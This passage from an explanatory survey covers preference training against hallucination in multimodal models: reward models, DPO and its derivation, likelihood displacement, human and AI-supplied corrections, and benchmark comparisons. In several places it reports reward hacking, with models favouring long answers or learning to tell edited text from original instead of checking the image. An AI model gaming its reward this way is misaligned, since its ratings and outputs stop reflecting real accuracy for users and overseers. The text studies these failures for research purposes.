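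Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to write a critique of an answer and then use it to score the answer. The training loss adds the Bradley–Terry loss to an imitation loss on the critiques. They tested the model on 170 pairs from their own data and counted how often it ranked every pair for a question correctly. Without critiques, the rate was 50%. Training on the annotators' notes raised it to 57%, and training on notes that GPT-4o had expanded raised it to 67%. When the model received human critiques at test time, the rate reached 87%. Better critiques would therefore help a great deal, although a human critique may also reveal which answer its writer preferred.

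The MM-RLHF reward model did much worse on other people's data. *VL-RewardBench*, a 2024 test with about 1,250 pairs of answers, covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. When it was released, GPT-4o chose the better answer 62.4% of the time and the open Qwen2-VL-72B 43.0%, which is below chance. The MM-RLHF model scored about 51% overall and about 50% on the hallucination pairs, no better than guessing.

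A policy trained on the MM-RLHF data showed the same pattern as LLaVA-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues used a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in reward. The MMHal-Bench score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open model from 2024, rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the share of its answers with a hallucination stayed at 38.54%. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell slightly, from 44.0% to 41.7%.

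Many newer reward models read both answers, write out an analysis and then name the winner. Developers can train these models with reinforcement learning too, by rewarding an analysis when its verdict matches the human label. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with general-purpose models on VL-RewardBench. The averages below give equal weight to the three parts of the test.

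| Judge | Type | Hallucination pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | critique, then score | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | general model | 67.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | general model | 76.5% | 70.9% |
| R1-Reward | reasoning reward model | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| UnifiedReward-think | reasoning reward model | 72.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | general model | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| MSRL (8 billion parameters) | reasoning reward model | 78.2% | 75.9% |

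Writing the verdict as text does not by itself explain the progress. Wang and colleagues trained one model to output a score and another to write a verdict, using the same multimodal data. The model that wrote verdicts was ahead by 2.3 points at 8 billion parameters but behind by 0.7 at 4 billion, and the scoring model was slightly better on hallucination pairs at both sizes. Most of MSRL's gain came from training on 400,000 text-only comparisons of answers before the multimodal data. Without this text stage, the average fell from 75.9% to 68.8%. The full method improved results on general questions by 18.2 points but on hallucination pairs by only 3.7. The text stage seems to have taught the model more about weighing answers than about checking them against an image.

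In *Rationale Matters* (2026), the reward model generates its own criteria before applying them. It chose correctly in 93.1% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, well above R1-Reward's score. Speed also matters, because online methods need scores for several answers to every question. The 4-billion-parameter reward model in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) scores a group of answers in one pass and has the highest average among open models on six reward tests.

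### What accuracy on a test is worth

Published accuracies for the same test are not always comparable. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) distinguishes overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, from macro accuracy, which averages the results for the different tasks. The choice of measure can change which model looks better. In *Learning What Matters* (2026), a reward model that scores answers along several dimensions reaches 71.8% macro accuracy, against 68.8% for the older Skywork-VL-Reward. Their overall accuracies are practically level, at 73.1% and 73.0%, because Skywork-VL-Reward does better on the hallucination pairs, the largest group.

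A reward model may also score well by relying on a shortcut. Multimodal RewardBench includes questions such as whether a person in a photograph is rich or poor. The right reply is that the picture does not show this. The scoring layer that Li and colleagues trained on edited captions judged 99.8% of these pairs of replies correctly on a 2-billion-parameter model and 19% on an 8-billion-parameter one. They attribute the gap to length, which happened to raise the score in one model and lower it in the other, so neither percentage measures bias.

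Li and colleagues also tested whether a more accurate reward model is more useful. Two scoring layers trained on different kinds of caption edits had almost the same accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed by 6.4 points on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench. The researchers then used layers of this kind to choose the best of 16 captions from the same model. Layers with good test scores chose captions with about as many invented objects as the model's ordinary output. Another layer, trained on correct and incorrect answers from the models it would have to judge, reduced the share of captions with an invented object by 5.1 points, even though its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the others.

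That result is limited because the same object labels supplied both the training signal and the final measurement, and because choosing among finished captions puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does. It still gives developers a reason to test a reward model on answers from their own policy before relying on its rank in a public test.

### Whose preferences, and how far people agree

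A reward model's standard comes from a small group of people and the instructions they received. Sun and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eight researchers with strong English supervised the annotators for MM-RLHF. For Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid subject experts $250 an hour. These groups may well agree on whether a street is empty, but there is less reason to expect them to want the same length, tone or amount of detail, or to represent users in other countries.

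People seem to agree more on whether an answer is correct than on which answer is better, though the tasks studied differ too much for an exact comparison. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators marked answers about images as correct or incorrect and agreed in 98.3% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.86. For *LPOI* (2025), three crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and chose the more accurate and reliable one, or called a tie. Alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. In *RECAP* (2026), ten trained annotators ranked answers, and agreement on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for how well the image supported the answers and 0.48 for coherence.

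Researchers remove much of this disagreement before they train or test a reward model. Yasunaga and colleagues discarded comparisons on which all three annotators disagreed or most saw no difference. When answers tied in MM-RLHF, annotators wrote a correct answer or added deliberate errors to a good one, so that every question had a clear winner. These are sensible ways to get clean data, but they leave out the close calls. The best models scored 72% on Multimodal RewardBench when it appeared, and Wang and colleagues report 91.1% for Gemini-3-Pro, but both figures are for pairs on which people had largely agreed.

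Reinforcement learning can turn any remaining disagreement among annotators into a stronger preference in the policy, an effect that the Bradley–Terry formula does not describe. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short description of the street and 40% a detailed one. The reward model then scores the short description about 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards the higher score rather than aiming to reproduce the 60–40 split, and only the KL penalty keeps the detailed description from becoming rare.

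## How does direct preference optimization learn from pairs and corrections?

Reinforcement learning for LLaVA-RLHF used four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and PPO's value model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the policy and the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method for text models by rewriting the RLHF objective so that the policy can learn directly from annotators' choices. They tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO.

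### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective, the average over the policy's answers of

r(answer) − β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

If the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the best one would be

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) / Z

Each answer starts from its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its reward. Z is the sum of π_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for r and putting the result into the objective gives

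β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the best policy.

The formula also shows how strongly β affects the result. The annotators' 60% to 40% preference for a short description of the street over a detailed one gives a score gap of about 0.4. If the reference model finds the two descriptions equally likely, the best policy at β = 0.1 writes the short one about 58 times as often as the detailed one. At β = 0.5 it writes the short one 2.25 times as often, and it reproduces the annotators' split only at β = 1.

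Nobody can compute Z in practice, because there are too many possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the formula solved for the reward:

r(answer) = β · log(π*(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β · log Z

Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels from the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a prediction of the annotator's choice that depends only on the two models' probabilities. Training puts the policy in the place of π* and fits it to the recorded choices, just as one would fit a reward model:

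loss = − log sigmoid(β · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

The quantity β · log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) is called the implicit reward. It is positive when the policy gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent of this form that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best policy.

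The proof assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. A real dataset contains a few thousand pairs, and the loss has no term for any answer outside those pairs. DPO can also learn the same shortcuts as a reward model, such as favouring short answers.

### A worked example

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so even a good description of the street has a large negative value. Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the description without the pedestrian and −42 to the one with the pedestrian, and β is 0.1. The table shows the starting point and two possible results of training. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards.

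| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | −38 | −46 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Result B | −43 | −51 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

The model already gives the chosen answer a slightly higher probability, but the margin starts at zero because the loss measures only changes from the reference model. In result A, the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 4. Multiplying the difference of 6 by β gives a margin of 0.6. The chosen answer is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected answer is about 1/55 as probable.

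In result B, the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 3 and that of the rejected one falls by 9. The difference is again 6, so the loss is the same, but the accurate description is now 20 times less probable than before training. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, whether their probabilities rise or fall.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight on both. As in reward-model training, this weight is proportional to the error in the predicted choice, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.35 once the margin reaches 0.6. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the text model could degenerate.

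### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Result B is common in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement, where the loss falls while the chosen answers become less probable on average. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers in which DPO drove the probabilities of both answers towards zero. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the drop also appears on data the model was not trained on.

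Whether this does any harm depends on which answers become more probable instead. Razin and colleagues studied the question by training text models, each on a single prompt, to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants with the same meaning, such as "yes", took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite of both answers, became more probable.

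The effect also appeared in a more realistic test, where preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two answers produce similar vectors inside the model. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers.

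This matters for image descriptions, where the two answers in a pair often share most of their words. Words before the first difference have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss. Later words do not cancel, even when they are identical, because they follow different text. Training raises the probability of "in front of a row of closed shops" after the accurate opening and lowers it after the false one. Both changes act on the same network, so they can interfere. However, Razin and colleagues found that measures based on word overlap failed to identify the harmful pairs, while their measure based on the model's internal vectors succeeded.

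In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in a newer multimodal model, InternVL3. They trained it on about 320,000 private preference pairs, leaving the image encoder and the connector unchanged. With DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. An implicit reward of zero means no change from the reference model, so at +2 the chosen answers were still more probable than before training. The paper therefore overstates the result by describing it as a collapse.

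DPO nevertheless made the models worse at POPE's yes/no questions about objects. The score fell from 88.48 to 86.89 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88.80 to 86.85 for the 8-billion-parameter model. To correct this, Huang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor that shrinks once the margin passes a target, which eases the downward pressure on that reward. The chosen reward then settled near +10, and the POPE scores rose to 89.22 for the larger model and 89.32 for the smaller one. With the factor fixed at 1, the larger model's score returned to 86.89.

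Displacement may not explain the whole drop. IPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss, barely changed the rewards in the runs that Huang and colleagues plotted. With IPO, the larger model still scored 88.71, but the smaller one fell to 85.57, below its score with DPO. Other remedies act directly on the chosen answer. For example, the anchor term in mDPO penalises the policy when that answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

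### Correcting answers instead of ranking them

RLHF-V changed both the preference pairs and the loss. Yu and colleagues argue that ranking whole answers works poorly when the answers are long. Suppose one description of the street gives the right number of cars but invents a pedestrian, while another leaves out the pedestrian but wrongly calls the cars red. Annotators often disagree about which is better. Even when they agree, the ranking does not show what a correct description would have been, and both answers may share a mistake.

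Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer into three parts:

Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n

Y_p is what people truly prefer, such as accuracy. Y_s is shallow bias, a pattern that happens to correlate with the chosen answers, such as the frequent use of certain words. Learning it leads to reward hacking. Y_n is noise from the many ways of wording the same content. The model needs more examples to learn the true preference when this noise is present, but the noise does not bias what it learns.

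To isolate Y_p, annotators rewrote only the false phrases in Muffin's answers to 1,400 prompts. Some prompts came from an existing instruction set, and GPT-4 wrote the others to request image descriptions. The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words. The two versions of each answer share most of their wording, so little noise remains. However, a correction that deletes a false phrase also shortens the answer, so Yu and colleagues go too far when they say that the shallow bias disappears as well.

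Plain DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Yu and colleagues replaced this sum with a weighted average, in a method they call dense direct preference optimization:

score(answer) = (1/N) · [sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ · sum of log p over corrected tokens]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, and γ was 5. If 4 of an answer's 64 tokens are corrected, the weighting raises their share of the sum from 4/64, or about 6%, to 20/80, or 25%.

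Dividing by N also works much like lowering β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. Suppose that training widens the gap on the corrected tokens by 6 and changes nothing else. With β at 0.5, the value used for RLHF-V, the margin in plain DPO would be 3 and the loss would be almost zero. In the weighted version, the margin is only about 0.19, so the pair keeps influencing training. Comparing the two losses therefore tests this effect as well as the extra weight on corrected words.

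### What the corrections achieved

Training Muffin with RLHF-V took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The improvement on MHumanEval was smaller. The share of answers with any hallucination fell by about 26% in relative terms, and more than half the answers still contained one. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination reported in the paper's abstract covers only object errors.

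The next table compares the weighted loss with plain DPO on the same corrections. Each figure is the share of answers that people judged to contain a hallucination.

| Errors counted | Muffin | Plain DPO | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type (MHumanEval) | 74.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| Objects | 33.6% | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Positions | 16.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Numbers | 26.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| Any type (MMHal-Bench) | 68.8% | 54.2% | 52.1% |

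On MHumanEval's 146 prompts, the weighted loss removed hallucinations from 28 answers in total and plain DPO from 25. Most of the gain therefore came from things other than the weighting, including the fine-tuning on VQAv2 that both versions had. The weighted loss did better on positions and worse on numbers, but these differences were only four to six answers, so either could be chance. The weighting may have added little overall because plain DPO already concentrates on the corrections. The text before the first correction is the same in both answers and cancels, so only the corrected phrase and what follows it can affect the loss.

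The corrections themselves made a larger difference. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training with 2,200 of the rankings collected for LLaVA-RLHF, the model hallucinated about as often as it did with only 200 corrected answers. But Muffin, the model being trained, wrote the answers that were corrected, while a LLaVA model wrote the ones that were ranked, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of correcting answers from the benefit of using the model's own.

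The same corrections helped LLaVA much less. Its hallucination rate fell by 5.9% in relative terms and the number of hallucinations by 13.8%, perhaps because Muffin had written the answers that were corrected.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned RLHF-V on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger model. RLHF-V then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. This fits Schulman's explanation that a model learns to invent details when its training answers go beyond what it can perceive, though longer descriptions also leave more room for mistakes. Learning from a correction requires less of the model, since it produced most of the chosen answer itself.

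### Giving serious errors more weight

RLHF-V's loss treats every correction alike, whether it removes an invented pedestrian or changes the shade of a car. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, proposed HSA-DPO, which takes the severity of errors into account. An AI model rates the error in each sentence as minor (1 point), moderate (2) or major (3). Sentences without an error count as 0, and the average over the whole answer, S, enters the loss:

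loss = − log sigmoid(β · [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − S · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

S equals 1 in plain DPO. A larger S gives more weight to any fall in the rejected answer's probability, so training pushes that answer down harder at first but eases off sooner. Because S averages over the answer's sentences, a major error doesn't always get more weight than in plain DPO. If one sentence in a four-sentence description invents a pedestrian and the others have no mistakes, S is 0.75. If that sentence is the whole answer, S is 3, and each step lowers the rejected answer three times as hard as it raises the chosen one. Huang and colleagues' remedy for displacement does the opposite by reducing the pressure on the rejected answer.

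Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO cut hallucinations by 76.3% on Object HalBench and by 36.1% on AMBER. Both figures are relative to the model before preference training, so they combine the effects of the severity score and the pairs.

*Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents HD-DPO, which measures a hallucination's severity partly by whether the model can recognise its own mistake. GPT-4V first finds and corrects the errors. The model then judges whether each false sentence contains a hallucination. The sentence scores 0.5 if the model detects the error unaided, 1 if it does so only when given GPT-4V's explanation, and 1.5 if it fails to detect the error even then. Errors of several types in one sentence raise the score, and an object error multiplies it by 1.2. A sentence with an invented pedestrian would get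 0.6 if the model detected the mistake without the explanation and 1.8 if it failed even with it.

The method has two more components. It selects images that the model describes much worse when noise is added, on the grounds that these are most likely to cause serious hallucinations. It also amplifies the image vectors for the regions that the corrected sentences describe. Xu and colleagues added the components one at a time to LLaVA-1.5, using 5,000 training images each time.

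| Training | CHAIR, sentence level | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 58% |
| Plain DPO, random images | 6.1% | 51% |
| Plain DPO, selected images | 5.6% | 49% |
| With severity weights | 4.5% | 44% |
| With severity weights and amplified regions | 4.1% | 41% |

On CHAIR, plain DPO with random images accounts for 41.2 of the 43.2 points gained. On MMHal-Bench, it accounts for only 7 of 17 points, and the severity weights add 5, or about five of the benchmark's 96 answers. These results give some support to severity weighting, mainly on questions that go beyond naming objects.

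A further experiment casts doubt on giving object errors extra weight. Xu and colleagues trained separate models on 1,000 examples of each type of error. Training on object errors lowered the CHAIR figure to 36.7%, and training on attribute errors lowered it to 37.7%, even though CHAIR counts only objects.

*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, 2026) compared plain DPO with HSA-DPO, using the 8,386 preference pairs that the HSA-DPO project released. Before training, 53.00% of LLaVA-1.5's outputs on Object HalBench contained an invented object. Plain DPO reduced this to 37.67% and HSA-DPO to 38.00%. On AMBER, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 35.90% to 25.20% with plain DPO and 25.10% with HSA-DPO. HSA-DPO's severity score made no visible difference, though each result comes from a single training run.

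Alqahtani and colleagues also tried using severity as a margin, so that a worse error requires a wider gap between the two answers. This version had the lowest hallucination rate on Object HalBench, at 36.00%. But its data also differed, because two AI judges had screened the pairs and another model had repaired some of those they rejected. When the judges received worked examples and the screening changed, the same loss gave 40.33%, worse than plain DPO.

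Judging from the formula, the margin probably had little effect on either result. With Alqahtani and colleagues' settings, the most severe error requires an extra gap of only 0.5 in log-probability. In the worked example, where the gap was 6, this would raise the loss from 0.437 to about 0.455. The difference between 36.00% and 40.33% more likely comes from the choice of pairs and from chance.

### Finding the words that matter

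RLHF-V relies on annotators to mark which words to emphasise. Later methods try to find these words automatically. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) weights each token by how much its probability depends on the image. In the street description, "bakery" should depend on the image far more than "of", so it would receive more of the training signal.

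Comparing the chosen and rejected answers is another way to locate the important words. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) finds the passage where the two answers diverge most and adds a separate loss for it. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ in an edited detail, with a matching edit in the text. One part of its loss counts only the tokens that describe the edited detail, while another scores the full answer to preserve the model's understanding of the whole scene.

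*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in text models. The method has the model judge which of two answers is better, then gives more weight in training to the tokens the model attended to while comparing them. This improved results on three tests of chatbot quality, but those tests do not measure whether an answer matches an image.

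Weights can also apply to whole pairs. In their training on false premises, Khayatan and colleagues gave the lowest weight to pairs whose answers were nearly identical or differed only in wording, because they considered such pairs a weak signal. Yu and colleagues had deliberately sought near-identical answers. The two positions are compatible if the few words that differ correct an error. For example, changing "red cars" to "grey cars" teaches the model something about the picture, but "several closed shops" in place of "a row of closed shops" is only a rewording.

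## Can AI models supply the preferences in place of people?

Human judgments are expensive, and they may not carry over from one model to another. Human corrections to Muffin's answers helped LLaVA much less than they helped Muffin. An AI labeller can judge a new model's answers within days and at much lower cost. It can rate complete answers, rewrite good answers to include errors, or check the claims in an answer one at a time. The choice of approach has a large effect on how well the training works.

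### Ranking answers with a stronger model

For *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 questions and instructions about 67,000 images and had at least four models from a pool of 12 answer each one. GPT-4V, given the image, rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was treated as preferred. Rating all the answers to a question cost about 0.4 US cents, while Sun and colleagues had paid about 30 cents for each human comparison.

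On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. When it disagreed with them, it had sometimes misread the picture or given an explanation that conflicted with its rating. Its scores for helpfulness and faithfulness had very similar distributions, and Li and colleagues suspect that it rated answers as more faithful when they seemed helpful. GPT-4V gave its own answers the highest average score, 4.70 out of 5, with LLaVA-1.5-7B next at 3.95. Its answers were probably better, but a model judging its own answers is also likely to miss its own errors.

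Li and colleagues used DPO on these ratings to train Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from 2023, and called the result Silkie. Its MMHal-Bench score rose modestly, from 2.89 to 3.02. To test whether the ratings mattered, they also trained versions that replaced them with a simple rule, either always preferring the longest answer or always preferring GPT-4V's. On the perception half of MME, a broad test of multimodal models, the original model scored 1,439 and Silkie 1,540. The length rule lowered the score to 1,334 and the GPT-4V rule to 1,210, so the ratings contained useful information beyond an answer's length or which model wrote it.

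*Silkie* (2023), an earlier paper on the same model, concludes from the length rule's failure that reward hacking through long answers may not be prevalent in multimodal models. That conclusion is too strong, because Sun and colleagues had already observed this problem in LLaVA-RLHF.

Imitation was a stronger baseline. A version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained to reproduce GPT-4V's answers from the same data scored 1,583 on MME perception. It also scored slightly higher than Silkie on MM-Vet, a test of mixed skills (50.7 against 49.9), although Silkie did better on MME's reasoning half. Some of Silkie's improvement may therefore have come from learning to answer like GPT-4V, which wrote more than a third of the answers in the dataset.

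### Planting errors in good answers

Zhou and colleagues' method, POVID, uses no ratings. They took 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as the chosen answers and had GPT-4V add plausible errors to create the rejected ones. GPT-4V added objects that often accompany those in the picture, or changed attributes and relationships. For example, it added fishing poles to an answer describing two men in a small boat, one of them watching television. For questions that require reasoning, GPT-4V put errors into the reasoning and changed the conclusion only where necessary.

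POVID also gets errors from the model being trained. It adds noise to the picture and records the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the good answer. This turns the knife-and-plate experiment into training data, since the model may choose "fork" where the good answer has "plate". This process runs throughout training, so the errors change as the model does.

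Before preference training, 66.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained an invented object, as measured by CHAIR. Training on GPT-4V's planted errors alone reduced this to 39.6%, the noise method alone to 50.4%, and the two together to 31.8%. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on other preference data, the rate was 56.3% with VLFeedback and 44.6% with the RLHF-V corrections.

POVID treats the original answers as correct, but LLaVA's instruction data has known errors, so some of these answers probably contain hallucinations.

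A model may also learn to recognise the editing instead of the errors. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, found signs of this in reward models trained on LLaVA-1.5. One trained on POVID ranked 99% of new POVID pairs correctly but only 24% of RLHF-V's. One trained on RLHF-V ranked 86% of that dataset's pairs correctly but only 12% of POVID's. Scores so far below 50% mean that the preference had reversed. In POVID, the chosen answer is the original and the rejected one has been edited, while in RLHF-V a person has edited the chosen answer. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the reward models had learned to tell original text from edited text, which they could do without using the image.

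The planted errors also need to be believable. When Amirloo and colleagues used a less capable language model to write them, the trained model performed worse.

### Checking answers claim by claim

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced the overall rating with a series of simpler judgments. Suppose the task is to describe the street photograph. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt with the same sampling settings, and only the random seed differs. The answers therefore tend to have a similar style, which leaves their content as the main difference. Three of them might be:

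- A: "Two grey cars stand on an empty street outside a row of closed shops."
- B: "Two red cars stand outside a row of closed shops near some traffic lights."
- C: "Two grey cars stand on a street while a pedestrian in a dark coat waits at the traffic lights."

A small language model splits each answer into factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. The labeller, a multimodal model, uses the image to answer each question separately. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.

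| Answer | Questions for the labeller | Rejected claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Are there two cars? Are the cars grey? Is the street empty? Are the shops closed? | 0 | 0 |
| B | Are there two cars? Are the cars red? Are the shops closed? Are there traffic lights? | 1 | −1 |
| C | Are there two cars? Are the cars grey? Is there a pedestrian? Is the pedestrian wearing a dark coat? Is the pedestrian waiting at the traffic lights? | 3 | −3 |

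Any two answers with different scores can form a pair. Here A is preferred to B and C, and B to C. Yu and colleagues randomly chose at most two pairs per question and trained the model on them with DPO. The improved model then wrote the answers for the next round. The researchers ran four rounds with 4,000 questions each.

The score can penalise one mistake several times. C loses three points for a single invented pedestrian, because the claims about the coat and the waiting depend on it. Answers that make fewer claims also have fewer chances to lose points, so A wins although it leaves out the traffic lights. To limit this bias, Yu and colleagues removed pairs with very short chosen answers until the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers was less than one word. Individual pairs can still favour the less informative answer.

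Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims worked better than scoring them by the percentage, although percentages would seem fairer to long answers. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs when counts were used and 83.3% when percentages were used. On Object HalBench, the model trained with counts invented objects in 13.3% of its descriptions, compared with 27.1% for the model trained with percentages. One possible reason is that adding obvious true claims to an answer lowers its percentage of rejected claims.

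Yu and colleagues compared several labelling methods by training LLaVA-1.5 7B on the preference pairs each one produced. The main labeller was LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 34 billion parameters.

| Source of the labels | Agreement with people | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
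| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The labelling model's labels were almost useless for training when it rated whole answers, but good when it judged one claim at a time. The comparison with GPT-4V is less direct because other models wrote the answers in VLFeedback.

The agreement figures are easy to overrate. Yu and colleagues counted agreement whenever people found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties raised the figures. This may be why GPT-4V's labels reached 92.3% in their test but only 76% in the test by Li and colleagues. Yu and colleagues may also have used a small sample, since 96.7%, 90.0%, 83.3% and 66.7% all match whole numbers out of 30.

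The results after all four rounds are stronger evidence. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the labeller's 12.6%. On MHumanEval, the share of its answers with any hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Silkie's share on the same test was 54.1%, compared with 61.0% for the model it was trained from.

Yu and colleagues also had OmniLMM, an open 12-billion-parameter model, label its own answers for preference training. Its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% on MHumanEval. GPT-4V's rates were 13.6% and 45.9%.

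Matching the style of the two answers also appears to matter. Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of its own answers to the RLHF-V questions, after which 10.1% of its descriptions contained an invented object. When they replaced the chosen answers with human-corrected ones, the figure was 25.7%, even though the corrected answers were more accurate. They attribute the higher rate to superficial differences in wording. But other models had written the answers that people corrected, so the experiment also changed whose answers LLaVA-1.5 learned from.

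### Three datasets on the same model

Published results for these datasets are hard to compare because each team used a different base model and training method. Amirloo and colleagues removed most of those differences by training LLaVA 1.6-7B with plain DPO on each dataset, once in full and once with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. In their version of MMHal-Bench, the judge sees the image as well as the reference answer. The coverage figures come from descriptions of COCO images.

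| Preference data | POPE | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.8 | 2.99 | 90.6 | 66.7% |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.1 | 73.5% |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
| POVID, 5,000 | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.4 | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |

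The human corrections in RLHF-V gave the best hallucination score but the worst score for general answer quality. The LLaVA-Bench score fell from 80.9 to about 71, and the model mentioned fewer objects in the pictures. Many corrections delete a false phrase, which may have taught the model to write shorter descriptions. This test used plain DPO instead of RLHF-V's weighted loss, so it does not reproduce the full method.

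VLFeedback raised the LLaVA-Bench score to about 91 but lowered the POPE score. Both changes mostly disappeared with only 5,000 pairs, so they depended on the amount of data. RLHF-V's low LLaVA-Bench score hardly changed with dataset size, which suggests that the pairs themselves are the cause.

LLaVA-Bench may also favour VLFeedback because GPT-4 judges that test, and the closely related GPT-4V rated the answers in VLFeedback. If the two models rate the same style highly, training on GPT-4V's ratings would raise the scores from GPT-4, whether or not people preferred the answers.

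Amirloo and colleagues next varied the parts of the VLFeedback pairs, using 5,000 pairs each time. They first kept the highly rated answers but replaced the rejected ones with copies into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. This raised the scores on MMHal-Bench from 3.00 to 3.33 and on LLaVA-Bench from 83.1 to 86.7, but lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.2 to 38.0. They then compared chosen answers from GPT-4V with chosen answers from the LLaVA-1.5 models, which are generally weaker than the model they were training. The MMHal-Bench scores were almost the same (3.02 and 3.01), and training on the weaker models' answers gave a slightly higher LLaVA-Bench score (88.6 against 86.8). The chosen answers therefore need not come from a stronger model, although GPT-4V's ratings still determined which of the weaker models' answers were used.

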